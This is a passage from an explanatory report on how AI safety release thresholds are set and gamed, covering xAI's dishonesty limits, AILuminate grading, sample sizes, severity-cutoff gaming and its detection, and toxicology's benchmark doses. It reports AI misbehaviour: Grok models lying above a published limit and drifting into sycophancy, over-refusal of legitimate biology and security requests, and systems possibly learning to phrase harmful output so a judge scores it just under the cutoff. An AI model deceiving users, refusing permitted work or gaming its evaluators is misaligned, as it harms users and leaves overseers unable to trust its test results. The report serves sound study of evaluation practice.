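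Other Grok models came close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its model catalogue, gives a rate of 47% for Grok 4 Fast when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The model was therefore below the limit with reasoning and above it without, and the framework did not specify which setting counted. For Grok 4.1 the rates were 49% with reasoning and 46% without, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

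xAI kept both limits in the December 2025 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). They are gone from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which contains no numerical limit for either test. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

The test changed too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. The later *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, reports 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The change is defensible, since few people would call an actor a liar, and the zoo scenario does ask the model to play a part. But these figures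 don't show how much of the drop came from a more honest model and how much from the new definition. A limit of 1 in 2 would also mean something quite different on the new test. SpaceXAI treats the 0.67% as an indicator for release but sets no pass mark.

Some of xAI's safety claims now depend on thresholds that readers can't find in the June framework. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. The model scored 67.4% on a test of virology lab troubleshooting, where the human baseline xAI gave for Grok 4.20 was 22%. If this test has a threshold, it must be above 67.4%, but readers can't tell how far above.

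Dropping the figures probably removed little direct protection, since a 50% limit was lenient and had not stopped the deployment of Grok Code Fast 1. But because the limit was published, outsiders could notice that xAI had exceeded it, which they can't do with an overall judgment.

### When a developer publishes no number

A developer's internal standards can stop a release even if outsiders don't know of a numerical limit. For example, a developer might shelve a finished model and explain only that it behaved too deceptively in the company's own tests.

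This explanation would not show whether the model exceeded a fixed rate or whether people looked at its behaviour and decided against releasing it. A published framework may not show this either. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, and it has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. But a tier describes a level of risk and does not by itself set the maximum share of deceptive outputs a model can produce and still be released.

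Shelving the model would still be good evidence that the developer will delay a product over its own test results. It would be weaker evidence that the standard was strict, because a bad enough model can fail even a lenient one.

### Grades that depend on another system

MLCommons, the nonprofit behind the AILuminate safety test, gives chatbots one of five grades. Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help non-specialists decide whether to release or buy a system. The highest grade sets an absolute limit on the rate of violating responses, while the others depend on how the system's rate compares with a reference system's.

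| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference's rate |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

For the original benchmark, MLCommons used as its reference the worse score of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems. Accessible systems had relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This guarantees that at least two such systems earn a grade of Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everybody.

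A chatbot's grade can therefore fall without any change in its behaviour. Suppose 2% of its responses are violations. If the reference's rate is also 2%, the chatbot is graded Good. If a later reference has a rate of 1%, the grade drops to Fair, and at 0.6% it drops to Poor. A company that buys only systems graded Good or better accepts violation rates below 3% in the first case and below 0.9% in the last. A limit that moves with the reference may suit a buyer who wants to keep up with the best available technology, but it doesn't show whether 2% is safe enough for the buyer's users.

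The October 2026 jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues kept the grade bands but changed the pool the reference is drawn from. "Accessible" now means having up to 31 billion parameters, and the reference is the accessible system with the second-lowest violation rate on plain requests. The researchers chose systems by downloads in the previous month, with at most one per vendor in each size class. Two of the ten selected systems then dropped out because their hosting service changed its offering, which left only three accessible systems.

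With three candidates, the reference is the middle one. If the best of the three had also dropped out, the weakest would have become the reference, and the grades of the remaining systems would have stayed the same or risen. So download counts and a hosting company's catalogue can affect whether a system is graded Good.

Maple and colleagues apply the same reference to plain requests and to jailbreaks, so that a system's two grades can be compared. The grade under attack can depend on whether "the same reference" means the same system or the same violation rate. Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 5% of responses to plain requests and 25% under attack. A system with a rate of 10% under attack is Fair against the 5%, but Very Good against the 25%. A gap this large is realistic, since the violation rates of the three accessible systems rose by about 21 percentage points on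 average under attack.

Comparing systems with a reference also only partly corrects for a faulty judge. If the judge misses the same share of violations in every system, the ratio between their rates doesn't change. False alarms do change it, because they add to both rates. Suppose the reference's true rate is 1% and another system's is 4%, which should earn a Poor. A judge that finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses would report about 3.9% and 6.5%. The second rate is only 1.7 times the first, so the system gets a Fair.

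### How many tests a limit needs

A limit as low as 0.1% requires a large test. If a system's true defect rate is p, the chance of seeing no defects in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a defect, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A tester who finds some defects needs more tests to reach the same conclusion.

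| Defects found | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The jailbreak benchmark has 264 plain requests. One violation is a rate of 0.38%, which is above the 0.1% limit for Excellent, so a system needs a perfect score on these requests to get that grade. A perfect score is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1%, eleven times the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would get a perfect score about 27% of the time. MLCommons' main safety test is much better suited to such a limit because it has more than 24,000 prompts per language, although about half are in a public practice set.

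These calculations assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If it catches only 80% of defects, finding none in 3,000 tests puts an upper bound of about 0.125% on the true rate, instead of 0.1%. The calculations also assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter, which is a bigger problem. A tester learns much less from 3,000 variations on 30 templates than from 3,000 unrelated prompts, and can't learn how a system responds to a jailbreak by asking only polite questions.

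A release rule should also specify how to handle uncertainty in the measured defect rate. System B met the 4% limit with 30 defects in 1,000 outputs, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as 4.05%. System A met the 1% limit with 8 defects, but its true rate could be as high as 1.4%. A company that wanted 95% confidence that a system was within its limit would release neither. System A would pass only if it had 4 or fewer defects in 1,000 outputs. Without a confidence requirement, a developer has little reason to run a larger test once a small one has produced a passing rate.

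### How manufacturers set several limits at once

Manufacturers have long used a method called acceptance sampling for this kind of decision. A buyer who can't check every item in a batch inspects a random sample, counts the defects and accepts or rejects the whole batch. The tables in ISO 2859-1, an international standard, specify how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow.

Inspectors usually sort defects into three classes. In an electric kettle, a live wire touching the metal case is a critical defect because it could kill somebody. A heating element that doesn't work is a major defect, and a small scratch is a minor one. The buyer and supplier agree on the definitions and a limit for each class, normally in the contract. Common limits for consumer goods are zero for critical defects, 2.5% for major ones and 4% for minor ones.

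For a batch of 3,000 kettles, the standard's normal inspection level requires a sample of 125. With the limits above, the buyer accepts the batch if the sample has no critical defects, at most 7 major ones and at most 10 minor ones. Seven out of 125 is 5.6%, well above the 2.5% limit for major defects. The tables allow this margin so that a supplier who keeps to the limit rarely has a batch rejected because of an unlucky sample. A batch passes this part of the inspection about 99% of the time if 2.5% of its kettles have major defects, and about 6% of the time if 10% do. The buyer and supplier can look up these risks before they sign.

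Like a safety test, the method can miss rare defects. If none of the 125 kettles in a sample has a live case, up to 2.4% of the batch could still electrocute someone. A sensible buyer would also want the factory to test every kettle for critical defects.

Separate limits would help with AI systems whose exceedance curves cross. A deployer could require both release rules from the start of this section, allowing at most 4% of outputs above a score of 3 and at most 1% above 5. System A would fail because it produces too many moderately harmful outputs, and System B because it produces too many severe ones. This seems better than a single limit, and nobody would have to agree on exactly how many scratches are as bad as one live wire.

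The buyer's agreement to the limits is harder to carry over to AI. xAI wrote two limits itself, released a model that exceeded one, and later removed both limits. A large deployer might be able to negotiate limits with a developer, but most chatbot users have no such contract. Unlike a batch of kettles, an AI system also produces outputs that depend on what people ask, so a sample that represents this month's requests may not represent next month's.

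### What a strict cutoff costs

A developer can lower a defect rate by making the model refuse more requests, since a refusal is almost never a defect. Under MLCommons' grading formula, a chatbot that refused everything would get a grade of Excellent if the judge made no mistakes. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". They also warn that developers may train a system to recognise the style of a jailbreak and reject prompts written that way, even when the request is harmless.

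To see the downside of safeguards, testers need to measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses. xAI did this for five models with HackerBench, an internal test of cybersecurity tasks. Each model had its developer's standard safeguards switched on.

| Model | Complied with harmful or dual-use requests | Refused benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
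| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

The Grok models complied least often with the requests in the middle column and refused none of the benign ones, so the results show no downside to their strictness. But this depends on how xAI sorted the requests. It put dual-use requests with those that a model should refuse, though many people have good reasons to make them. For example, a security engineer might want to find out whether an attack would work on her own company's network, and Grok's refusal to help her would count as a success. If xAI had classed dual-use requests as legitimate, the same refusals would have counted as over-refusal, and the Grok models might have looked much worse.

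The effect on legitimate users is easier to see in another xAI test, which contains biology questions that the company describes as non-malicious but potentially useful for biological weapons work. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe questions, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5, and xAI presents the increase as an improvement. At that rate, a scientist with an honest question of this kind would be refused about nine times out of ten.

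That may still be the right policy. If helping to make a biological weapon is 1,000 times as bad as refusing an honest scientist, then to minimize expected harm the model should refuse whenever the chance of giving such help is above about 0.1%. Developers can also give trusted users different access. xAI, for example, reserved the right to answer restricted questions from vetted users such as safety auditors and large business customers.

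Efforts to avoid over-refusal can raise other defect rates. xAI suggested that Grok Code Fast 1's dishonesty rate was high partly because safety training had taught the model to answer any request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. A model trained this way may also go along with a request to mislead a tourist.

A release rule could limit over-refusal as well as harmful outputs. xAI could have set both limits in 2025, because the benchmark behind its 1-in-20 limit contained benign questions about biology and chemistry as well as restricted ones. It set a limit only for the restricted questions, so a model that refused every question in the benchmark would have met it.

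## Does an adjustable cutoff invite gaming?

An adjustable cutoff lets a tester lower a defect rate without making the system safer. Whether testers do this depends on what they gain from a lower rate and how likely others are to notice. Researchers have documented gaming of AI benchmarks, but the clearest evidence on how people behave near a cutoff comes from schools, economics journals and restaurant inspections.

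### Four ways to lower the rate

System A, the hypothetical system from earlier, has a defect rate of 5% at the default cutoff, above the acceptance limit of 3%. The company behind it has four ways to report a better figure.

| Route | Incentive it needs | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the cutoff after seeing the results | People judge the system by its rate and don't check the cutoff | The cutoff is missing, or differs from the last report or the tool's default |
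| Change the scale or the judge but keep the cutoff's number | People check the number but not its meaning | The same outputs get different scores under the new set-up |
| Report only favourable categories | People look at an average, or don't know what else the company measured | Categories are missing that earlier reports or rivals' reports include |
| Train the system until its outputs fall just below the cutoff | An output just above the cutoff counts as much as a severe one | Unusually many outputs score just below the cutoff and unusually few just above |

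System A would pass if the company moved the cutoff to 4. The company could instead reword the scale so that moderately detailed gore counts as Low, and truthfully say that it still uses "above 3". Leaving out a category can also lower the average defect rate. Microsoft's researchers reported an average of 3.75% for Phi-4-Mini across four categories. They published the results for all four, but without violence the average would have been 3%.

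Training is the only one of these routes that changes the system. To meet the 3% limit, System A needs 20 fewer defects, and the easiest ones to remove are probably among the 30 outputs that scored 4. If these become milder, the system is slightly safer, although the 20 worst outputs remain. But the system might instead learn to phrase equally harmful content so that the judge scores it 3. People rescoring a sample would then give those outputs higher scores than the judge did.

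Training methods differ in how much they encourage a system to stop at the cutoff. If a system earns full reward for any output that scores 3 or less and no reward for higher scores, it gains the full reward by going from 4 to 3 and nothing more by going from 3 to 0. OpenAI's reward for safe completion, described earlier, gave partial credit to borderline answers, so a model trained on it has less incentive to stop at a particular cutoff.

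### Selective reporting in AI benchmarks

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries during the study period. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical versions.

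Identical models can get different scores by chance, so a company that publishes only its best score tends to overstate its model's performance. The same would happen with defect rates. Suppose a version of System A has a true defect rate of 5%, and the company needs a measured rate of 4% or less on 1,000 outputs. That version has about an 8% chance of passing. If the company tests ten versions with the same true rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 57%. Developers have good reasons to compare many versions, but they should then retest the chosen one on new prompts, or at least report how many versions they tried.

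Companies can also keep a whole system out of a safety test. One of MLCommons' results pages for AILuminate lists three systems that met its requirements but are absent from the results: xAI's Grok-3-Preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and an NVIDIA version of Llama 3.3. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A company that asks for an omission may already know that its system did badly, but the page does not show which reason applies to which company. Readers can at least see which systems are missing.

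None of these cases involves a developer moving a severity cutoff, or training a system to stay just below one, to pass a safety test, and Chatbot Arena has no severity cutoff. The AI cases show that companies take advantage of selective reporting when a benchmark allows it. That they would also game cutoffs is an inference. Outsiders would also struggle to spot a moved cutoff if the developer doesn't publish it, and Phi-4-Mini's cutoff was not published.

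### Pupils near the pass mark

A school judged on its pass rate gains nothing when a very weak pupil improves slightly but still fails. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms that held schools to account for how many pupils reached a set standard: a district programme from 1996 and No Child Left Behind, a federal law introduced in 2002. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. The required standard differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to pupils near whichever standard applied.

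Nobody in this account had to cheat, and a safety team with a target for its defect rate could behave the same way. It could work on outputs that score 4 because they are easier to fix than those that score 7. The defect rate would fall, but the share of outputs above a cutoff of 5 would not change.

### Results just past the significance line

Economists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Le and colleagues (2015) collected 50,000 tests published in three leading economics journals between 2005 and 2011. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many slightly below 0.05. The surplus made up 10% to 20% of the barely significant results.

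Journals prefer significant results, which would keep some nonsignificant ones out of print, but Brodeur and colleagues conclude that this can't explain the whole pattern. They think researchers try several ways of analysing the data and choose one that gives a significant result. Gorajek and Malin, in *Comment on "Star Wars"*, questioned some of the method's assumptions and gathered data to check them. Their findings support the original conclusions.

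Choosing a severity cutoff after seeing the results is similar to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their analysis until a result passes a fixed significance threshold. A safety tester may be able to adjust the cutoff as well as the analysis.

### Restaurant inspectors and the A grade

The closest parallel to a severity judge is the restaurant inspector in Los Angeles County. Restaurants start with 100 points and lose some for each violation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, which the restaurant posts in its window. Most violations have a fixed penalty, but for eleven the inspector deducts either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity.

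Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, analysed 140,163 inspections from October 2014 to September 2016. The most common score was 90. That alone proves little, because a restaurant may do just enough cleaning to get an A, so Makofske looked at how inspectors judged severity. If a restaurant has lost 8 points and the inspector finds one more violation from the list of eleven, a 2-point deduction gives 90 and an A, while a 4-point deduction gives 88 and a B. If a second restaurant has lost only 6 points, the same deductions give 92 or 90, both an A. An inspector who ignores the grades should be no more likely to choose the milder deduction for the first restaurant than for the second.

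Inspectors were 28% to 40% more likely to choose the milder deduction when the grade depended on it. The pattern held for all eleven violations, including poor hand washing, which staff could easily avoid during an inspection at almost no cost. Of the 13,656 restaurants that got an A this way, about two thirds did so only once, which doesn't fit a deliberate policy of minimum effort. Makofske estimates that inspectors may have manipulated as many as 5,921 scores, or 27% of those where their decisions about severity could change the grade.

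In 2017, the county added a 3-point penalty for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, found that the penalty created new situations in which the inspector's choice of deduction decided the grade, and that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the milder deduction in them. The inspectors who responded most to grades also seemed to be stricter in general, so dismissing them might have made inspections worse.

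Unlike a restaurant inspector, an AI judge doesn't score in front of a restaurant owner, but its instructions can reveal the cutoff, as one of the GPT-4o prompts that Wan and colleagues tested did. A judge given only the scale can't favour one side of the cutoff. Makofske also objects to letter grades because they make two points near 90 matter far more than two points elsewhere. Posting the numerical score would weaken the incentive this creates, and publishing the whole exceedance curve would do much the same for a safety test.

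### How to detect bunching

Statisticians have developed tests for unusual numbers of scores on one side of a cutoff. The tests were made for regression discontinuity studies, which estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing people just above and just below the score that qualifies them for it. The comparison fails if people can push their own scores past the cutoff. Economists have faced the same concern in mortgage lending, at a credit score of 620.

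McCrary's density test, introduced in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, estimates the density of scores on each side of the cutoff and checks whether the two estimates match at the cutoff. If nobody controls their score exactly, the density should change smoothly there. As expected, McCrary found no jump in popular elections to the US House of Representatives but did find one in roll-call votes within the House, where sorting was likely.

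A simpler version counts the observations in a narrow window on each side of the cutoff. If the cutoff has no influence, each observation should be about equally likely to land on either side. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) gives an example with 53 of 100 observations on one side. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 62% of the time, so the example shows no sign of manipulation.

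The counting test goes wrong with whole-number severity scores. System A has 50 outputs that scored 3 and 30 that scored 4. If both scores were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the test would suggest gaming. But System A's counts fall at every step of the scale (80 outputs scored 2), as expected when severe outputs are rarer than mild ones. With a continuous score, a tester could narrow the window around the cutoff until this slope hardly mattered, but on Microsoft's scale the window can't be narrower than one point on each side. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), the test also works for discrete scores, but the tester has to supply the probability of landing on each side of the cutoff. Nobody knows what that probability should be for severity scores.

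Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, developed a test for manipulation around a cutoff when scores are discrete. The test assumes that the number of observations changes fairly smoothly from one score to the next, so the counts at neighbouring scores indicate how many to expect at the cutoff. Frandsen applied it to votes on whether workers should have a union and found signs of manipulation in close elections. The manipulation favoured employers when Republicans controlled the federal labour board and unions otherwise.

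A rough version of the idea works for System A. If each step up the scale divided the count by the same factor, the number of 3s would be the square root of the product of the number of 2s and the number of 4s.

| | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Expected number of 3s | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 49 | 5% |
| After 6 outputs move from 4 to 3 | 80 | 56 | 24 | 44 | 4.4% |
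| After 20 outputs move from 4 to 3 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 28 | 3% |

The last row is easy to detect, and it even has fewer 4s than 5s, of which there are 12. The middle row is harder to detect because chance would produce a deviation that large about one time in six. The smooth pattern is also an assumption, since the definition of a 3 may cover more kinds of content than the definition of a 4. Frandsen's test requires the user to choose by hand how much unevenness to allow, which gives a tester another setting to adjust.

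A test that finds no manipulation is also weak evidence that none occurred. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 published regression discontinuity studies. In more than 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% jump in density at the cutoff.

Comparing several systems would probably help more than a cleverer formula. If the same judge gives unusually many 3s to every system on the same prompts, the scale is the likely cause. If only one system gets them, that system's training is a better explanation. Testers could also have the judge score each output several times and average the scores, which gives finer steps than whole numbers.

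None of these tests would catch a company that moved the cutoff, because moving it doesn't change the scores. To detect that, researchers would need to collect published rates from many companies and look for a cluster just under the acceptance limits, as Brodeur and colleagues did with p-values. Two Grok models had dishonesty rates just under xAI's limit, but two figures are far too few to show a pattern.

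### Legitimate reasons to respond to a cutoff

Bunching can also come from real improvement. Hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours, and paid fines if they missed the target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013 and found a very large spike in waits ending just before four hours. To estimate what the waits would have looked like without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times further from the four-hour mark. Their ten-minute intervals gave them plenty of points for the fit, but a severity scale with eight scores would have only six left after excluding the two around the cutoff.

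They estimate that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average and reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%. Staff could have produced the spike by recording false times, but the last digits of the recorded times suggested that this affected fewer than 1% of records. The target did distort some decisions. Doctors admitted more patients, apparently in part to meet the target, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. To find out whether a cluster of 3s in a safety test is good news, someone would similarly have to check whether the outputs had become less harmful.

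Moving the cutoff can also be legitimate. The earlier cost calculation gave a cutoff of 3 for a tester who counts outputs with more than a 25% probability of harm. If a more careful review found that only 20% of the outputs scoring 4 were harmful, the correct cutoff would be 4, and System A's defect rate would fall from 5% to 2%. A company that only wanted to get below its 3% limit would make the same change. Similarly, when a US state lowers the pass mark on a school test, the public may find it hard to tell whether the state had a good reason or just wanted better results.

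Outsiders can't know a company's motives, but they can ask whether it fixed the cutoff before it saw the results. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. They found no evidence that registering a study in advance was enough on its own to reduce the manipulation of results. When researchers also committed to a detailed analysis plan, the evidence was consistent with less manipulation. A company's promise to apply "a severity threshold" would therefore do little to prevent gaming. The company would need a plan that specifies the scale, the judge and its instructions, the prompts, the categories, the cutoff and the acceptance limit. It would also have to write the plan before running internal tests, because a team that has seen the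 exceedance curve already knows which cutoffs would produce a pass.

If the company later changes the cutoff, it should record its reason, and that reason should apply equally to changes that make its systems look worse. SpaceXAI's reason for no longer counting obvious role-play as lying applies to any developer's model, so it meets this standard better than an exception for one coding model would.

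The easiest check is to report the results under both the old and new cutoffs, for example "5% above 3, and 2% above 4". Readers can then see how much of the improvement came from the change. If the judge or the scale has changed, the tester can rescore the old outputs with the new one. Reporting both results is more useful than recording a reason for the change, because it works even if nobody can verify when or why the company made its decision. It would not reveal a cutoff that was too lenient from the start.

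### How MLCommons tries to prevent gaming

MLCommons sets the line between violating and nonviolating responses in AILuminate, so developers can't move it, but they could still train their systems for the test. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the organisation publishes some prompts for practice and uses private ones from the same pool for official results. A system that does much better on the practice prompts than on the private ones has probably been trained for the test.

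Testing a commercial model usually means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so private prompts may not stay private. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a "privacy-preserving environment".

MLCommons also has rules for developers, which Ghosh and colleagues describe. Developers may not study the topics in the benchmark's hazard categories and tune a system to refuse questions about them. They may advertise a grade only for a system with the same weights, system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and safety features as the one tested. A company that adds a new system prompt must present the resulting system as untested. Anyone who publishes a grade must give the benchmark's version number and label results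 from retired versions as obsolete.

MLCommons also keeps its judge private and has people check a sample of its verdicts. If developers had a copy of the judge, they could build it into their product and block every response it would count as a violation. The measured violation rate would fall to almost zero, but the harmful responses that the judge misses would still reach users.

Developers who break the rules may lose the right to use the benchmark's trademarks, and MLCommons may publicly correct their claims. It can also ban a system permanently, even for an accidental violation. These penalties are serious for a company that advertises its grade, but they depend on MLCommons detecting the violation. It relies on technical checks and developers' own periodic declarations, and tuning a model to refuse certain topics can look a lot like ordinary safety training.

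The rules are weaker against selective reporting. Sponsors of the first release could choose whether to appear in the results, which would bias the list if they knew their grades before deciding. Ghosh and colleagues list a strict limit on the number of evaluations a developer may run among the possible safeguards that MLCommons did not adopt for that release. A developer could therefore, in principle, test ten versions and advertise only the one that happened to score best.

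## How does toxicology govern its cutoffs?

Toxicologists derive a safe dose for a chemical by following a written procedure, and public agencies usually publish the choices they make in applying it. The procedure still requires a lot of judgement about which changes in the body count as harm and how much margin to leave for uncertainty.

Toxicology's record is mixed. Two agencies set limits for bisphenol A that differ by a factor of 1,000, but anyone can trace the difference to particular choices. For many workplace chemicals, companies helped write the limits on their own products, using evidence that outsiders mostly couldn't obtain.

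### From a rat study to a safe dose

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) describes the agency's preferred method. Assessors choose an adverse effect, such as a tumour, and a study that recorded it at several doses. They fit a curve to the results and pick a benchmark response, a small increase in how often the effect occurs. The dose at which the curve reaches that increase is the benchmark dose. Because a study is only a sample, the assessors calculate a lower 95% confidence bound on this dose. They divide that bound by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between animals and people, for unusually sensitive people and for gaps in the data.

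For effects that an animal either has or doesn't have, assessors often measure the increase as extra risk:

extra risk = (share affected at the dose − share affected at zero dose) ÷ (1 − share affected at zero dose)

The guidance works through an example with these results, in arbitrary units of dose:

| Dose | Animals affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| 8 | 6 of 50 | 12% |
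| 21 | 15 of 49 | 31% |
| 60 | 20 of 45 | 44% |

With a benchmark response of 10% extra risk, the assessors look for the dose that affects 11.8% of animals (the 2% background rate plus a tenth of the other 98%). EPA fitted seven standard curves and rejected two that fitted badly. Three of the remaining five were identical for these data, so the five curves gave three different estimates of the dose.

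| Curve | Benchmark dose | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic (best fit) | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Multistage, gamma and Weibull | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Log-probit | 6.4 | 1.7 |

The lower bounds differ about fourfold. EPA considers that range too wide to choose the best-fitting curve, so it recommends the lowest bound, 1.7, as a cautious estimate. The example stops there, but if assessors then applied the common factors of 10 for differences between animals and people and 10 for variation among people, the safe dose would be 1.7 ÷ 100 = 0.017. The best-fitting curve would have given 0.052, three times as much.

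The choice of benchmark response also changes the benchmark dose. For the best-fitting curve, the extra risk at dose d is roughly d ÷ (d + 66), which gives 10% at a dose of 7.3, 5% at 3.5 and 1% at 0.67. Assessors who chose 1% would rely on a dose less than a tenth of the lowest that any animal received.

Assessors' beliefs about what happens at very low doses can make an even larger difference. Dividing by uncertainty factors suits effects that disappear below some level of exposure. When EPA expects the risk to shrink in proportion to the dose, as it often does for cancer, by default it draws a straight line from the lower bound down to zero extra risk. In the example, the line starts at a risk of 10% and a dose of 1.7. If regulators accepted an extra risk of 1 in 100,000, the permitted dose would be 0.00017, a hundredth of the dose permitted using uncertainty factors. EPA chooses between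 the two methods based on how the chemical is thought to cause the effect, and the choice can't be made from the animal counts in the table.

### Why small studies used to pay off

Before benchmark doses came into use, assessors usually started from the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose at which researchers had detected no adverse effect. In practice, "no adverse effect" mostly meant no statistically significant effect.

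In EPA's example, 6 of 50 animals were affected at a dose of 8, compared with 1 of 50 at zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time, so by the usual standard the dose of 8 counts as having no observed effect, even though the extra risk at that dose is about 10%. Dividing that dose by 100 gives a safe dose of 0.08.

Suppose the researchers had used 100 animals in each group and found the same percentages. The difference would be significant, so 8 would become the lowest dose with an observed effect, and the study would no longer contain a no-effect level. Assessors have routinely divided by an additional factor of up to 10 in such cases, which would lower the limit to as little as 0.008. A company that paid for the larger study could therefore end up with a limit ten times stricter, although the chemical was no more harmful.

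EPA lists this among the old method's main faults. If none of 10 animals shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, and if none of 50 does, it could be as high as 7%. Simulations and reanalyses of older studies found that doses labelled as having no observed effect raised the response rate by about 5% to 20% on average.

The benchmark method reverses the incentive, because a larger study narrows the confidence interval, which tends to raise the lower bound and so the permitted dose. EPA still allows the older method when the data are too poor to fit a curve. An AI release rule with no confidence requirement has much the same weakness as the older method.

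### Who decides what counts as an effect

Pathologists often grade damage as mild, moderate or severe. To calculate a benchmark dose from these grades, EPA suggests that assessors can merge them, for example by counting every animal with "greater than a mild effect", which amounts to a severity cutoff.

Assessors make two decisions about measurements such as body weight. They first decide how large a change is important, perhaps 10% of an adult animal's weight, and can then count the animals that changed by at least that much. They also decide how many more such animals to allow as the benchmark response, perhaps 10% extra risk. The 10% weight change resembles the severity cutoff in an AI test, and the benchmark response resembles the acceptance limit. EPA warns that sorting animals into affected and unaffected discards information, including the average weight loss, and it prefers to fit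 the curve to the measurements themselves when it can.

EPA's guidance leaves it to experts on each effect to decide what counts as adverse, and it doesn't fix the benchmark response either. Assessors can use 5% or less for plainly harmful effects, or more than 10% for early signs that come before any illness. For studies of people, 1% is typical. EPA asks for a written justification each time. For yes-or-no effects, it also wants every assessment to report the dose for 10% extra risk, whatever level the assessors used for the limit, so that readers can compare chemicals. The guidance states that this 10% is a reporting standard and "not a default".

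The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) proposed firmer defaults. According to Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT), the default benchmark response for animal studies is 10% for effects recorded as present or absent and 5% for effects measured on a continuous scale. A default gives assessors less room to pick a convenient level, though it may suit some effects badly.

EPA also requires assessors who leave out some of their data to give a clear reason and present the results with and without the omitted doses. In one of its examples, many animals in the highest dose group had died early. Leaving that group out improved the fit of the curve and raised the lower bound by a third, from 46.2 to 61.6. The omission looks reasonable, but a reader who disagrees can still use 46.2.

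EPA released a draft of this guidance in 2000, and an external review panel and members of the public discussed it at a workshop that December. After reviews inside the government, EPA published the final version in June 2012. The guidance is not binding on anyone, including EPA.

Agencies also try to separate the science from decisions about how to act on it. In 1983 the National Research Council advised the US government to distinguish clearly between risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous something is, and risk management, which chooses the response. EPA still follows that report's steps for risk assessment. The distinction is useful, but it can't keep value judgements out of the assessment, as Douglas's case of the rat livers showed. EPA's guidance says that when the fitted curves disagree, assessors may need to make "a science policy judgment".

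### A thousandfold disagreement over bisphenol A

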